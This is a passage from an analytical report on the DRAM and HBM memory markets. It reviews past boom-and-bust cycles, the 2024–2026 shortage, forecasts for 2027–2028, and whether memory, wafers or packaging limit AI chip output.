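Most makers stuck to their investment plans anyway. Samsung's output in the second quarter of 2007 was 31% higher than a year earlier. The press called it a chicken game, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Each maker believed the largest producer would have the lowest costs, and hoped someone else would give up first. Then the financial crisis hit. The price of a common DRAM chip fell from as much as $2.29 earlier in 2008 to $0.58 at the end of the year,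 and some chips sold for less than their materials cost.

In March 2009, Promos and Powerchip in Taiwan were running their factories at 15% and 23% of capacity, while Samsung was at 89% and Micron at 100%. Price alone doesn't explain the Taiwanese cuts, since Samsung and Micron faced the same prices. The Taiwanese companies had run short of cash, and their foreign partners had stopped buying from them in order to keep their own factories full. Qimonda, a large German maker, had already declared bankruptcy in January.

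Prices recovered in the second half of 2009. People were buying smartphones in huge numbers, the first large cloud companies were expanding, and the memory in a typical server was rising from a few gigabytes to tens of gigabytes. Makers had cut investment during the crisis, so supply was short again. But prices peaked in the first half of 2010. Patel and colleagues report that the contract price of "DDR3 2Gb" memory fell 46% by November, from about $46.50 to $25. "2Gb" means a single 2-gigabit chip, but these prices are too high for one, since 1-gigabit chips had cost $2.29 or less in 2008. They make sense for a 2-gigabyte module, which holds sixteen 1-gigabit chips, at about $2.90 per chip before the fall. The percentage fall is the same in either case.

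This time, makers increased supply largely by upgrading their processes, moving from 60-nanometre production in 2009 to 30-nanometre in 2012. PC shipments were weakening just as they did so, and Lee describes 2010 to 2012 as a period of chronic oversupply. Patel and colleagues count 2010 as a supercycle, but Lee calls it a recovery that "did not last long".

Prices were steadier from 2013, and in a paper published in June 2015 Lee concluded that the cycle would fade now that three large makers remained. That same month, Hutcheson wrote that DRAM was in a glut and that prices had collapsed that year. He added that he had predicted an end to gluts in 2000 and in 2008. The DRAM market then went through two more full cycles.

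### The server boom, 2016 to 2019

Cloud companies drove the next upcycle by buying large numbers of servers, each with more memory than the last generation. Server DRAM is also more profitable than DRAM for PCs and phones. Micron went from a small loss on revenue of $12.4 billion in fiscal 2016 to a profit of $14.1 billion on revenue of $30.4 billion in fiscal 2018.

Industry profits peaked in the second half of 2018. High prices had led makers to add capacity and upgrade their manufacturing processes faster. At the same time, the hyperscalers bought less and customers used up the memory they had stockpiled. Micron's revenue fell 23% in fiscal 2019 and fell again in fiscal 2020, to $21.4 billion. The company stayed profitable throughout, so this was a mild bust compared with 2008. In its annual report for fiscal 2022, Micron said its average DRAM price had moved by as much as 35% a year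 in either direction since 2017.

The 2018 cycle is the closest precedent for the present boom because many of the customers are the same. Hyperscalers had real and growing uses for memory that year, and their data centres kept expanding afterwards, but they still cut their purchases enough to help turn a shortage into a glut. Large buyers can cut purchases whenever they have stock to run down, which is one reason memory makers could have a bad year even if long-term demand for AI is strong.

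### The pandemic cycle, 2020 to 2023

The next cycle began with lockdowns. People working and studying at home bought PCs, and cloud companies bought servers to support them. Customers feared running out, and Patel and colleagues describe widespread double and triple ordering, with some companies placing years' worth of orders. Equipment arrived late and labour was short, so makers could not expand quickly. Prices peaked in 2021.

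After the 2018–2019 downturn, memory makers were cautious about building new factories and mostly upgraded the ones they had. The bust that followed therefore fits poorly with the simple account in which high prices finance too many factories. Much of the excess was memory that customers had already bought, so a bust can evidently happen without a building spree if buyers stockpile enough. In September 2023, Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2023 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2023) said PC and phone makers had only recently worked through their surplus and data centres were still doing so.

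The downturn was severe. Micron's revenue halved, from $30.8 billion in fiscal 2022 to $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, and it lost $5.8 billion, according to Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). Its DRAM revenue fell 51%, nearly all of it because of lower prices. Micron reported in its fiscal 2025 annual report that yearly changes in its average DRAM price over five years ranged from an increase in the low 40% range to a decrease in the high 40% range. If the largest decrease came in fiscal 2023, as seems almost certain, the number of bits Micron shipped fell by less than a tenth that year.

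The industry's output also fell that year. Micron had cut wafer starts by nearly 30% from the 2022 peak and expected total DRAM supply to shrink in 2023. Demand for bits still grew, though by a mid-single-digit percentage rather than the usual mid-teens, and AI servers were already selling well.

The cuts helped cause the next shortage. Micron permanently reduced the number of wafers it could produce by moving idle equipment to its newest processes, which need more steps per wafer. It expected other makers to have done the same and warned that restoring the capacity would take a long time. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, calls the present shortage in some ways a "classic reversal" after the 2023 glut. In June 2026, Micron (2026) forecast revenue of about $50 billion for one quarter, more than three times its revenue for all of fiscal 2023.

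### What a compute forecast should include

Patel and colleagues say that past supercycles tended to peak and turn down within one or two years. The cycles above mostly fit this pattern, with one clear exception.

| Upcycle | Shortage lasted | Fall in DRAM prices afterwards | Slump lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993–1995 | Nearly 3 years | 78% in eight months | About 3 years |
| 2006 | About 1 year | 75% during 2008 alone | About 2 years |
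| 2009–2010 | About 1 year | 46% by November 2010 | About 2 years |
| 2016–2018 | About 2 years | Up to 35% in a year | At least 1 year |
| 2020–2021 | 1 to 2 years | Nearly half in a year | About 2 years |

The price falls are not strictly comparable. Some are one chip's drop from its highest to its lowest price, while the last two are changes in Micron's yearly average price, which hides the extremes. The dates are approximate because a shortage has no official beginning or end.

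Given this record, a forecast of AI compute that runs to 2030 should include at least one memory downturn, but not a date for it. Lee defines the silicon cycle as having no identifiable period, and the peaks in the table are between three and eleven years apart, even without lesser cycles such as the one that ended in 2001. It makes more sense to assign each year a probability of starting a downturn, and a higher one the longer prices have been high and companies have been building factories.

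The current upcycle may already have outlasted the one-or-two-year rule, depending on when it began. By the summer of 2026 it had lasted nearly three years, as long as the Windows boom, if it began in September 2023, when Micron said prices had reached their lowest point. It had lasted less than two years if it began in late 2024, when SemiAnalysis started warning of the shortage. So under the rule, the peak is either due or late. Morningstar's *Micron Technology Inc MU*, an analyst report from 2026, calls memory highly cyclical and describes a peak as "on the horizon".

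The cycle matters a great deal to a forecast in dollars, since the average price of DRAM has risen or fallen by more than 40% within a year. For a forecast in chips, the history supports uneven growth in memory supply far better than a collapse, because supply in bits kept growing fast in 1996 and shrank only slightly in 2023. The estimates based on Dean's forecast showed that uneven growth barely changes the compute stock if it averages out within two years. The larger danger is that makers cancel investment during a slump and then have too few factories when demand returns.

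All these numbers come from ordinary DRAM, and HBM is less of a commodity. It has few buyers, and makers have to qualify each product with them. But Micron warned in its fiscal 2025 report that if HBM demand weakens and makers switch back, the extra supply could cause a glut of ordinary DRAM. Suppose a fifth of all DRAM wafers go to HBM and half of those switch back. Wafers for ordinary DRAM would rise from 80% of the total to 90%, an increase of one-eighth, without any new factories. Total bits would also rise, because a wafer holds more bits of ordinary DRAM than of HBM.

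Much of the case for another bust draws on a history by Patel and colleagues, who do not expect one on the usual schedule. They think this upcycle will be larger and longer than earlier ones.

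## The case that the present shortage is lasting

Patel and colleagues call the present shortage a once-in-four-decades event. People who expect it to last think the conditions that produced past booms and busts have changed. AI companies care less about the price of memory than phone and PC makers do, and each generation of AI hardware carries more memory than the last. DRAM makers can no longer get many more bits out of their existing factories, so they would need years to build new ones before a glut could occur.

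### Prices from 2024 to late 2026

Memory makers came out of the 2023 glut with less capacity, and from 2024 they devoted a growing share of it to HBM. The price of ordinary DRAM rose moderately at first. As late as the third quarter of 2025, the market research firm TrendForce expected contract prices to rise only 10% to 15%, according to I-Connect007's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends*. But TrendForce expected consumer buyers to pay 40% to 45% more for DDR4, the generation before DDR5.

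In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix, reportedly for up to 900,000 wafers a month, about 40% of the world's DRAM output. These were not firm orders, but other buyers placed aggressive extra orders that quarter and still struggled to get enough, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. By February 2026 cloud companies, server makers and PC makers were all short of DRAM (TrendForce, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%* reports a forecast that flash prices would rise 70% to 75% in the second quarter, faster than DRAM prices.

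Prices rose more slowly in the summer because phone and PC makers were reaching the limit of what they could afford, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). The table shows TrendForce's price estimates. Revenues marked "about" are calculated from reported growth rates.

| Quarter | Rise in contract price of ordinary DRAM | Total DRAM revenue |
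|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 10–15% (forecast) | about $41 billion |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | $54 billion |
| Q1 2026 | 90–95% | about $97 billion |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (forecast) | about $155 billion |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% (forecast) | $193 billion |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (forecast) | not yet known |

Contract prices in the third quarter of 2026 were about five times those of a year earlier, if we take the middle of each range. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose by a similar factor, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*.

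Nearly all the extra revenue came from higher prices. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments in bits rose only about 4%. That 4% may be the growth over the previous quarter rather than the year, but even if bits had grown 20% over the year, the average price would have nearly quadrupled. The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, compared with about $1 for server modules at the 2018 peak.

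HBM helped start the shortage, but by late 2026 the price of ordinary DRAM was rising faster. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell. Counterpoint says this is because AI agents rely heavily on general-purpose servers, which use DDR5. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) had already predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e, the HBM generation then in use. If that happened, makers lost part of their reason for moving wafers to HBM.

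### How AI companies respond to price

*Why the memory market is still tight* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, makes the strongest form of the argument about demand: "Memory is no longer a cyclical commodity." Sales of phones and PCs depend on seasons and upgrades, so their demand for memory drops after each peak. AI companies keep running the services they have already launched while adding new ones, so IDC expects their demand to compound.

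This idea got a small test in late 2026, when some Chinese cloud companies cut the amount of server DRAM they planned to buy for 2027 outside their long-term agreements. North American cloud companies quickly took up the supply at about five times the previous year's price, as 권 reports in *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (2026), a Korean news article.

The high price has still changed what server buyers order. TrendForce found that some demand had moved from high-capacity server modules to smaller ones, according to Hartware's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*.

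Cloud companies' budgets also set a limit. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), published in August, forecast that memory would take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capex grew 50%. For every $100 of capex in 2026, $47 would go to memory and $53 to everything else. In 2027 that $100 would become $150, with $102 for memory and $48 for the rest. Cloud companies would then spend less on processors, buildings and power equipment combined than they did the year before, which is hard to believe during an AI boom.

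The consulting firm Deloitte, citing SemiAnalysis, puts memory's share of data-centre investment much lower, at 30% in 2026 and 36% in 2027. If total investment grows by the same 50%, spending on everything else would rise by more than a third at those shares. How long AI companies can keep ignoring the price of memory depends a good deal on which estimate is more accurate.

Demand can also fall for reasons other than price. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports several that TrendForce listed in late November. Changes in US policy could slow data-centre construction. Nvidia may change how it finances neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips. International tensions affect where advanced chips can go. Chinese cloud companies cut their flash orders partly because they could not get enough GPUs, and a company without accelerators has little use for the memory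 that goes with them, however cheap it is.

### More memory in each machine

HBM per accelerator has already risen steeply, and in Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin racks the growth is in ordinary DRAM, much of it low-power DRAM in SOCAMM modules. *高盛：記憶體明年最缺 2028恐跌2成* (2026), a Taiwanese news article by 陳, reports that Goldman Sachs expects demand for SOCAMM to grow 75% in 2027 and 58% in 2028. Goldman expects demand for server DRAM other than HBM to grow 63% in 2026, 32% in 2027 and 21% in 2028.

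Those rates are high, but they fall by two-thirds in two years. Engineers can also find ways to use less memory. In March 2026 TurboQuant, a compression method for language models and search systems, reportedly cut memory use sixfold in tests. Memory makers' share prices fell on the news, although contract prices kept rising. Cheaper inference may lead people to run more of it, so compression could save less memory than the tests suggest.

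### Fewer bits from each upgrade

Memory makers used to meet most new demand by shrinking their memory cells. Patel and colleagues estimate that this raised the number of bits per wafer by about 58% a year when progress was fastest, but by only about 7% a year over the past decade. If demand for bits grows 20% a year, makers now need about 12% more wafers each year (1.20 / 1.07), or roughly three-quarters more after five years. At the fastest rate, they would have needed fewer wafers each year.

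Many production lines still use older processes, and upgrading them gives a maker a one-time gain that the ten-year average leaves out. TrendForce expects upgrades as well as added capacity to raise shipments in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Once makers have upgraded most of their lines, further growth has to come from new factories, which Deloitte says often take three to five years to build and bring to full production.

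Flash is a useful comparison because the AI boom raised its price too, and Samsung and SK Hynix are its two largest makers. But flash makers can still increase density quickly, by stacking more layers of cells and storing four bits in each cell. Flash prices rose by about 70% in the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce expects output to grow 25% to 30% in 2027. It expects contract prices to be flat or fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of that year, and the decline to spread to all flash products from the second.

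Flash and DRAM also differed in demand. North American cloud companies did not buy enough extra flash to make up for the Chinese cuts, and TrendForce expects phone and PC makers to put less flash in each device. The flash market therefore gives some support to the idea that slow progress in density is prolonging the DRAM shortage, but it counts against the broader claim that AI demand has ended the memory cycle.

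### What the memory makers expect

In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, the chairman of SK Hynix's parent company SK Group, said the shortage would last until 2030 and that wafer supply was 20% below demand. Micron's management expects the market to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to *强劲的2027、审慎的2028*, a Chinese news article (张, 2026). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company had already sold 75% of its 2027 output and that customers wanted more over the next five years than it could promise. Samsung said it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices. SK Hynix now plans to finish its four-factory site at Yongin in 2033 instead of 2045.

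Memory makers gain if people believe their predictions of a long shortage, because a customer who expects scarcity until 2030 will accept a higher price, sign a longer contract and perhaps pay in advance. Order figures are better evidence than predictions, but order books were also full before earlier busts, partly because customers were ordering more than they needed. The makers' spending is more convincing. Micron invested more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026 and plans to invest substantially more in 2027, which would be a costly risk if it didn't believe its own predictions. But such investment also ended past shortages by increasing supply.

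Makers have some control over how long the shortage lasts. IDC describes supply as "managed", with makers holding back output and letting prices reflect scarcity. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, so the industry sources may be describing the supply left for buyers without large contracts. If makers' restraint is part of the cause, the shortage could end early, because any maker could raise output to gain market share.

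### Outlooks for 2027 and 2028

Independent forecasters disagree by two years or more about when the market will ease. The November forecasts in the table come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) and 陳's article.

| Forecaster | When | Outlook for DRAM |
|---|---|---|
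| IDC | June 2026 | Shortage persists beyond 2027 in key segments |
| Deloitte | Mid-2026 | Tight until 2029 or even 2030, if hyperscalers keep buying |
| Counterpoint | November 2026 | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce | November 2026 | Prices may level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | 2027 is the tightest year in over 15 years; prices fall about 20% in 2028 |
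| BNP Paribas | November 2026 | Supply and demand near balance as early as mid-2027 |

Later forecasts are less bullish, and TrendForce changed its view within weeks. In its July *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026), TrendForce expected the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027. On November 6 it still expected price rises to gain momentum in the first quarter, according to TechRadar, but on November 18 it forecast that they would slow. A week later it cut its forecast for 2027 revenue. On November 27 it forecast that the first broad fall in DRAM prices would come in early 2028, or in late 2027 if server purchases slow more sharply. Morales (2026) points out in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that this is much earlier than the makers predict.

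TrendForce expects contract prices to rise more slowly in 2027, by 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second, and 0% to 5% in each of the last two. Prices would then end 2027 between 8% and 31% higher than a year earlier. Even if prices stopped rising at the end of 2026, the 2027 average would be about 27% above the 2026 average, because prices rose so much over the course of 2026.

Goldman Sachs's forecast that the DRAM shortage will ease in 2028 depends on demand growth slowing. It estimates that supply will fall short of demand by 4.1% in 2026, 5.1% in 2027 and 1.2% in 2028. It expects demand to grow 24% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, and supply to grow 22% in 2028. These figures imply that supply grows about 23% in 2027, nearly the same rate as in 2028. If demand grew 24% again in 2028, the shortfall would widen to about 6.6%.

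The bank's outlook therefore depends on seven percentage points of demand growth two years ahead, and nobody can forecast demand that precisely. Goldman lowered its estimate of the 2028 shortfall from 3.9% to 1.2% in a single revision. It also expects the price to fall while the market is still slightly short, so even a modest easing of the shortage could push prices down.

Still, memory can stay expensive even after prices start to fall. Goldman expects SK Hynix's price for ordinary DRAM to rise 32% in 2027 and fall 19% in 2028, which would leave it about 7% above its 2026 average (1.32 × 0.81 ≈ 1.07). Companies buying memory for AI servers would then face a third year of very high prices, even though the 2028 decline would be a downturn for memory makers' shareholders.

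Investors seem to expect something worse. On November 23, Samsung's shares closed at their lowest since March and SK Hynix's at their lowest since April, according to the Korean news article *반도체 호시절도 내년까지"…삼전닉스 목표가 잇따라 낮춘 IB들* (김, 2026). In Goldman's analysis, those share prices already reflect zero growth in cloud companies' capex in 2028 and memory prices 40% below Goldman's earlier forecast.

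### The record of earlier forecasts

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, by the analyst Bajarin (2026), compares old forecasts of the chip market with what happened and with the current model of his firm, Creative Strategies. The table adds two other forecasts for DRAM and flash together, from Zafar's *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply* (2026) and IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026). TrendForce's figure for 2026 is calculated from its forecast for 2027 and the growth it expects.

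| Forecast of memory revenue | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, 2024 | $206 billion | $214 billion | $214 billion |
| UBS, early July 2026 | – | $992 billion | – |
| Creative Strategies, late July 2026 | $230–240 billion | $550–570 billion | $800–850 billion |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | – | about $1,010 billion | $1,572 billion |

The 2024 model was based on an ordinary recovery from the 2023 glut that would level off once prices returned to normal. Its revenue forecast was only 10% to 14% too low for 2025 but will be too low by a factor of nearly five for 2026. DRAM alone brought in about $444 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, twice the model's forecast for DRAM and flash combined for the whole year.

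Creative Strategies' figure for 2026, published in an article about having been too cautious, now also looks far too low. TrendForce's estimate is 1.8 times as high. UBS had published a forecast very close to TrendForce's estimate three weeks before the article, so analysts' forecasts for 2026, made in the same month of that year, differed by more than $400 billion.

These forecast errors support the view that this boom is unusual, but they are mostly errors about price. When supply can barely grow and some buyers will pay almost any price, a small shortage can multiply revenue. The jump in revenue is therefore weak evidence of how long the shortage will last. Since a shortage of about 4% raised prices this far, a small surplus could also lower them a long way.

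TrendForce's quarterly price forecasts have been too low in this boom, and at least one was too high in the last downturn. It raised its forecast for price growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 from 8–13% to 18–23%, and prices then rose 45–50%. It raised its forecast for the next quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. Asia Business Daily's *Q3 DRAM Price Forecast Revised Down Again* reports that in 2022 TrendForce first expected consumer DRAM prices to fall 3–8% in the third quarter, then 8–13%, then 13–18%. When a forecaster has erred in the same direction for months, a change in the direction of its revisions is a warning. TrendForce's November cut was small, but if the 2022 pattern repeats, more cuts will follow.

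### A lasting shortage or a long upcycle

In earlier upcycles, people also said that the market had changed, and they usually had a good reason, such as Windows or the growth of cloud companies. But Lee's and Hutcheson's predictions of a calmer market proved wrong. The usual mistake was to assume that because demand would keep growing, supply would stay behind it. That is easy to believe in a shortage, when order books are full and new factories are years from opening.

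Most of the evidence available in late 2026 fits both a lasting shortage and a long upcycle. For example, memory makers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter, which would be expected in either case. The clearest evidence will be the price of memory after the new factories open. In an ordinary bust, it would fall close to the cost of production, as it did in 2007, whereas in a lasting shortage it might fall somewhat and then settle well above cost while factories stayed full.

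The 2018 and 2022 downturns began when customers ran down their inventories, as they do in TrendForce's weaker scenario, so a rise in cloud companies' memory inventories could be an earlier sign of a bust. Goldman expects high prices to shrink demand for PC memory by 2% in 2027. If phone and PC makers put memory back into their devices as soon as prices ease, they will absorb some of the new supply and slow the fall in prices.

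Flash prices will probably fall before DRAM prices do. If flash prices drop close to production cost within a year, DRAM prices could still stay high, because DRAM makers cannot raise output as easily. But it would be hard to keep arguing that AI companies' demand is enough to hold memory prices up.

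## Whether memory is what limits AI chip output

The scarcest input limits the number of working accelerators, so a memory shortage directly reduces that number only if HBM is scarcer than processor dies, advanced packaging and powered data-centre space. Expensive DRAM therefore does not by itself mean fewer AI chips. The invented numbers below show how many accelerators, in millions, each input would support.

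| | Processor dies | Packaging | HBM | Powered space | Accelerators running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM is scarcest | 11 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| The same, with a fifth less HBM | 11 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| The same, with a fifth more HBM | 11 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| HBM is plentiful | 11 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| The same, with a fifth less HBM | 11 | 12 | 10.4 | 13 | 10.4 |

Losing a fifth of the HBM cuts accelerator output by a fifth in the first case and by only about 5% in the second. Extra HBM raises output until the supply of processor dies becomes the limit. Data-centre space differs a little from the other inputs, because companies can store finished chips until a building is ready.

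### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each component went into chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It added its estimates of chip sales to the number of chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then multiplied these volumes by the quantity of each component in a chip, allowing for dies and packages that fail, and compared the result with supply in the weeks when factories would have used the components.

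| Component | How Epoch AI estimated world supply | Four designers' share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | Makers' HBM revenue and market shares, checked against Micron's figure of $35 billion for the whole market | Over 90% by value |
| Packaging | Reported capacity at the end of each year, with steady growth in between | Over 90% |
| Advanced processor wafers (3 to 5 nanometres) | TSMC's revenue divided by an assumed price per wafer, scaled up for other makers | About 12% |

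Many of the inputs are uncertain, including prices, failure rates and delays, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. This repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Epoch AI reports the middle result and the range that contains 90% of the results. Its detailed methodology gives slightly lower central shares, at about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for wafers.

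The annual shares are weak evidence for Epoch AI's conclusion that HBM and packaging limited chip output in 2025. HBM has few uses outside AI chips, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it in a glut as well as in a shortage. Epoch AI also measured HBM supply by what makers sold, so an idle production line would not lower the share. The low share for processor wafers doesn't prove that wafers were easy to get, since Apple and other customers had already reserved many of the others.

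Changes during the year are more informative. The four designers used 98% of packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and their share stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from 64% at the end of 2024 to 85% in early 2025 and 97% at the end of 2025, by which time SK Hynix and Micron had sold out. Packaging was therefore probably the limit in early 2025, and HBM was probably the limit by the end of the year. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones, and that the unexplained remainder could be idle capacity, other buyers or error.

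The 97% also includes HBM that Nvidia had bought but not yet used. Under Epoch AI's central assumptions, Nvidia added about $1 billion of HBM to its stock that quarter, or 9% of the HBM market. A company whose production was limited by HBM would not normally have that much to spare, although it might buy early if it feared a worse shortage. Nvidia also reportedly had 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. Those chips contained enough HBM for about 340,000 B300s.

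The study's spending data are a better reason to expect HBM to become a tighter limit. The four designers' spending on HBM grew 2.6-fold in 2025, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion, close to the 2.7-fold growth in compute additions. But the whole HBM market grew only 1.9-fold. The designers made up the difference by taking a larger share of it, partly because US export controls cut sales to China from December 2024. With 90% of the market, they could gain only 11% more HBM by taking the rest, so from 2026 their supply can grow little faster than total HBM output.

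### The tightest input in late 2026

Epoch AI's component estimates end in 2025, so the evidence for 2026 comes from industry analysts and the companies themselves. In March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were the main limit on AI chip output, followed by memory. Packaging was still tight but easing. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 were all moving to 3-nanometre production at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to use just under 60% of those wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Epoch AI's figure of 12% was for an earlier year and counted 3- and 5-nanometre wafers together, so it gave little sign of how much 3-nanometre production AI would use.

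TSMC was still short of capacity in October. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean news article, reports that the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC said demand exceeded supply even after it had checked customers' finances, their data-centre construction and the available power. But its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. More capacity should come from TSMC's second Arizona factory, which is due to start production in the third quarter of 2027, and from an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, due in the first half of 2028, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*.

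TSMC has an interest in reporting strong demand, but its account agrees with the earlier evidence that chips were scarcer than powered space. It is harder to tell whether wafers or HBM limit output more, and the answer probably depends on the chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processors come from TSMC's 5-nanometre family of production lines, so a 3-nanometre shortage does not limit them directly, and HBM is the likelier limit. Rubin needs both 3-nanometre wafers and HBM, which are both scarce. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin in 2026.

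A rough calculation suggests that there was little spare HBM supply. Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits (4.4 billion gigabytes) in 2026, enough for about 15 million accelerators with 288 GB each. If they were all B300s, they would add about 38 million H100e, compared with 33 million under growth of 2.5-fold a year. The true ceiling is somewhat higher, because Rubin does more arithmetic than a B300 with the same amount of HBM.

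When two inputs are almost equally scarce, more of one doesn't help much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could make 0.7 million more Rubin processors if it reassigned a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers that phone makers had reserved for 2026. Those processors would need about 200 million GB of HBM, nearly 5% of the year's total. The estimate implies only about six Rubins per wafer, which looks low. If each wafer yielded more processors, the extra ones would need still more HBM.

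Neither shortage stopped Nvidia's growth. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 110% in a year. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Higher prices explain some of the increase but hardly all of it. In November Nvidia announced agreements with two suppliers to expand production of substrates, the small boards on which chip packages sit, so the next limit may be an input that is not usually counted as one.

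### How HBM grows when total DRAM barely does

Memory makers can increase HBM output without building new factories by taking wafers from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with HBM4. The lower density of HBM dies explains less than a factor of two of this difference. Dies and stacks that fail presumably account for much of the rest.

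Suppose a maker has 100 wafers and uses 20 for HBM. If an HBM wafer holds 1 unit of memory and an ordinary wafer holds 3, the maker produces 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary DRAM. Moving 10 more wafers to HBM raises HBM output by half, to 30 units, and cuts ordinary DRAM by an eighth, to 210. Total output falls 8%. HBM can therefore grow fast in a year when DRAM bit growth looks poor, partly because making more HBM lowers that growth.

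By March 2026 makers had less reason to move wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on HBM under existing contracts. The average DRAM price in the third quarter was $1.90 per gigabit, or about $15 per gigabyte. HBM takes three times the wafer area per gigabyte, so it would have to sell for about $45 per gigabyte to earn the same revenue from each wafer. Chiam and colleagues expected that AI chip companies would have to pay more for additional HBM in 2027. Makers do seem likely to keep moving wafers to HBM. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* (2026), published in July, forecasts that HBM's share of DRAM wafers will rise again in 2027.

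### How much phone and PC memory is left to take

IDC repeatedly changed its forecast for smartphone shipments as the shortage worsened. The 2027 figure in the August row is calculated from IDC's later revision.

| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2025 | +1.2% | – |
| December 2025 | −0.9% | – |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | – |
| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% |
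| August 2026 | −16.7% | about −3% |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% |

Memory was not the only cause. Popal, Reith and Scarsella (2025), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025*, attributed the first cut partly to Apple's decision to move an iPhone launch from late 2026 to early 2027. But by February, Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, described "a tsunami-like shock originating in the memory supply chain". In May, IDC (2026) still expected the decline to be nearly over by the end of the year.

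Shipments of the cheapest phones fell most, because their makers had almost no profit margin to absorb the higher cost. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) reports that shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter, and forecasts a 27% fall in total shipments in the second half of the year. Third-quarter shipments fell 22%, which was still a record (IDC, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*, 2026). This smaller fall helps explain why IDC's December forecast was better for 2026 than its earlier one, although much worse for 2027.

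By that forecast, phone shipments in 2027 will be about 25% below their 2025 level and PC shipments about 24% below. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports IDC's estimate that supply agreements and AI orders take about half of all DRAM and flash capacity. Forecasters disagree about how much further phone shipments will fall. *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (IANS, 2026) reports that Counterpoint expects a decline of only 6% in 2027.

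Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% cut in consumer device shipments would free about 28 billion gigabits of memory, or 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026. That is nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand in bits, but HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. The freed wafers would therefore increase HBM output by only a fifth to a quarter.

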